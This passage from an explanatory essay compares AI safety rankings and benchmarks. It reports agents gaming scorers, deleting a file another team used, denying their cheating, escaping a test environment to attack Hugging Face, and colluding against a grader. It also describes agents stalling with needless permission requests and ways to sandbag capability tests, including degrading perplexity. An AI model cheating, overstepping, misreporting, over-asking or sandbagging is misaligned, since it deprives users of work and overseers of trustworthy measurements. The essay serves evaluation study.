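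The tracker's closest match to the Alignment Index is its test of reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's scoring rule without doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent meant to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

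| | Alignment Index | Reward-hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Visitors' real sessions | Prepared scenarios |
| Leading models | Several from OpenAI | Four from OpenAI, led by GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in 0.8% of runs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sixth | Joint fifth (4.1%) |
| Claude Fable | Ninth | Joint fifth for version 5.2 (4.1%) |

The Arena places come from IT之家's account of the preliminary table in October. The two rankings agree about as well as anyone could expect, with OpenAI's models first and Anthropic's close behind. But labs released new models between the two, so this compares companies more than identical systems.

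Agreement also doesn't prove that both tests measure good behaviour in general. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios and found a general factor behind many kinds of aligned behaviour, similar to the one behind people's results on different intelligence tests. This could explain why the two rankings agree. The paper also cites earlier evidence that many safety benchmarks mostly track capability. A more capable agent can finish more tasks without cheating, so a low cheating rate may partly reflect skill.

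Models rank differently depending on which hazard is tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, although Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. A buyer whose agents read untrusted web pages might reasonably prefer one of these models to a model that cheats less.

Sampling error also affects the ranking. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, could easily be luck, though its lead over xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, is too large for chance to explain.

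A low cheating rate on one set of tasks is also weak evidence of a low rate on others. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July, and all of them cheated. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most would not admit it when asked. Also in July, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them had exchanged messages on ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents can therefore game a benchmark without anyone at the lab intending it.

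#### How definitions move models

A publisher can change the order of models by changing its definitions, even if no model changes. In October, Arena replaced one signal in a related ranking of agents, and many models changed position. The old signal measured how many turns an agent needed to recover after a failed command, while the new one measures how often commands fail.

Suppose one agent fails on 1% of its commands and needs three turns to recover, while another fails on 10% and recovers in one turn. The second agent would have ranked higher under the old definition but ranks lower under the new one. The new definition is better because the old one gave no credit for avoiding errors. Arena explained the change publicly, but a lab that had trained its agents to recover quickly would still have dropped in the ranking through no fault of its own.

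### Rising without behaving better

The easiest way for a company to improve its safety grade is to answer the survey and publish more documents. Companies without a safety framework got some credit for signing general safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic. Reviewers can mark down documents that lack substance, but they can't inspect what happens inside a company.

On the Alignment Index, an agent could avoid unauthorized actions by asking permission before every step, and avoid false claims of success by never saying plainly that it had finished. Users would find such an agent tiresome and might well vote against it in Arena's other rankings. A lab could also enter a more cautious version of its model than the one it sells, as Meta entered a chattier version of Llama 4. That would violate Arena's rule that the ranked model must match the public one, if Arena applied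 it, but the lab might still get some attention before Arena noticed.

Gray Swan's private scenarios make it hard to train on the exact test, but an agent can still lower its cheating rate by giving up on hard tasks. Suppose it cheats in 8% of runs, always after struggling with a hard task. If its developer trains it to abandon half of those runs before it cheats, the rate falls to 4%, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5's. This is some improvement, since stopping is better than cheating, but the agent is no better at the work. Publishing how many tasks each agent completed honestly would help readers distinguish agents that do the work from agents that give up.

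Models may also behave well because they recognize a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary use when prompted to do so. The finding doesn't show that they adjust their behaviour without such a prompt. Arena uses real sessions, which should be harder to recognize as tests because the requests come from people with their own purposes, but an agent might still recognize Arena's software.

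Gray Swan's commercial ties to AI developers are another possible weakness. It funds its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but, like Arena, it also sells private evaluations to developers. These could show a customer what kinds of scenario to train for without revealing the public test's questions. Gray Swan is also developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. It is mildly reassuring about Gray Swan's independence that it published a very poor result for an Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which fell to prompt injection 94.3% of the time when attackers had 15 attempts.

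### When a high score brings limits

A lab has a reason to look weaker than it is if a high capability score can delay a product or bring in a regulator. This is an exception to the assumption so far that labs want to look good. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging.

Labs can already face restrictions when a model looks too capable. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, on national security grounds. No published score triggered that order, but a lab that expects similar treatment has less reason to advertise its models' abilities in areas such as hacking.

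The worked model of gaming also applies when labs want lower scores, with the sign reversed. Suppose a lab must delay a release if its model scores above 100, and avoiding the delay is worth $5 million. Hiding r points costs r²/(2a) million dollars, where a is the lab's skill at gaming. With a skill of 10, a lab whose model would honestly score 104 can hide 4 points for $0.8 million, so it avoids the delay. A lab whose model would score 120 would have to spend $20 million, so it accepts the delay. At that skill level, hiding is worthwhile for every lab with a true score between 100 and 110. Labs would therefore report an unusual number of scores at exactly 100 or just under, and an auditor could look for that cluster.

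Labs may find it much easier to hide capability than to fake it, because they can easily make a strong model fail a hard problem but can't easily make a weak model solve one.

#### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure.

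Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is one divided by the typical probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If that probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8, and lower is better. Perplexity makes it hard for a lab to look *better* than it is, because an evaluator can use text written after the model's training, which the model can't have memorized, and because there is no pass mark that every good model soon reaches.

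They do not protect against a lab that wants to look worse. Suppose the lab mixes the model's predictions half and half with an even spread over 100,000 possible words. The probability of the right word falls from about 1/8 to about 1/16, and the perplexity doubles to about 16. The model's ranking of the words stays the same, so a user who always takes the top-ranked word would notice no difference. An evaluator with full access to the model could find and undo a trick this crude, but one who received only the reported figures could not.

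Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He also argued that it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This can make a model much better at solving problems without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would therefore restrict training on text prediction more tightly than reinforcement learning.

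That shift could also make behaviour worse, because a measure meant to slow dangerous progress could favour the kind of training in which models learn to cheat. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) links reward hacking to developers' reliance on reinforcement learning. It also cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct.

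Kaplan's objections to using perplexity as the only trigger are strong, but they don't rule out a limit. Labs could combine several measures, including ones that customers watch. A lab that wants to sell a coding agent needs high coding scores, so hiding its ability there would cost it sales. Buyers don't choose models by perplexity, so a lab would lose no sales by reporting a worse figure. Outside evaluators would still need access to each lab's most capable model, even if the lab uses it only internally.

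Labs can also change a limit they don't like. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that thresholds in existing safety frameworks are rarely numerical, that OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group, and that OpenAI's framework allows looser requirements if competitors take fewer precautions. A clear number that several labs agree on would be harder to reinterpret after a model crosses it, though labs could still game it.

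### Whether an advocate can also measure

The strongest case against the Future of Life Institute as a judge is its own list of indicators. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A lab could run careful tests and protect whistleblowers but still lose credit for disagreeing with the institute about a ban.

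If every indicator counted equally within its area, each of these would make up one sixtieth of the overall grade. A company that went from no credit to full credit on one would gain about 0.07 points. That would have restored OpenAI's C+ and lifted xAI out of the failing grades, but not changed the order of the top three companies, which are at least 0.27 points apart. The reviewers choose their own weights, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

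Publishers that don't campaign also make value judgments when they choose what to measure. Arena treats popularity with its visitors as worth ranking, and Artificial Analysis decides how much coding should count. The institute at least states its aims and publishes the evidence it gave its reviewers, so readers who disagree can discount the indicators that reflect its politics, which they couldn't do with a hidden commercial interest.

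The World Bank's Doing Business index supports both sides of this argument. Critics had long complained that its indicators favoured deregulation, and governments that wanted a higher rank had to accept that view of good policy. But the Bank had openly stated its aim for years, and the scandal that ended the index concerned altered data. Readers could allow for the Bank's preference for lighter regulation because it was visible in the published method, but they had no way of knowing that managers had privately pressed for changes to China's figures.

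An advocate is therefore most trustworthy when it scores facts that others can check rather than relying on confidential judgement. The institute could reduce the doubt by publishing each reviewer's grades without names and a second set of totals that excludes the survey and the superintelligence statement.
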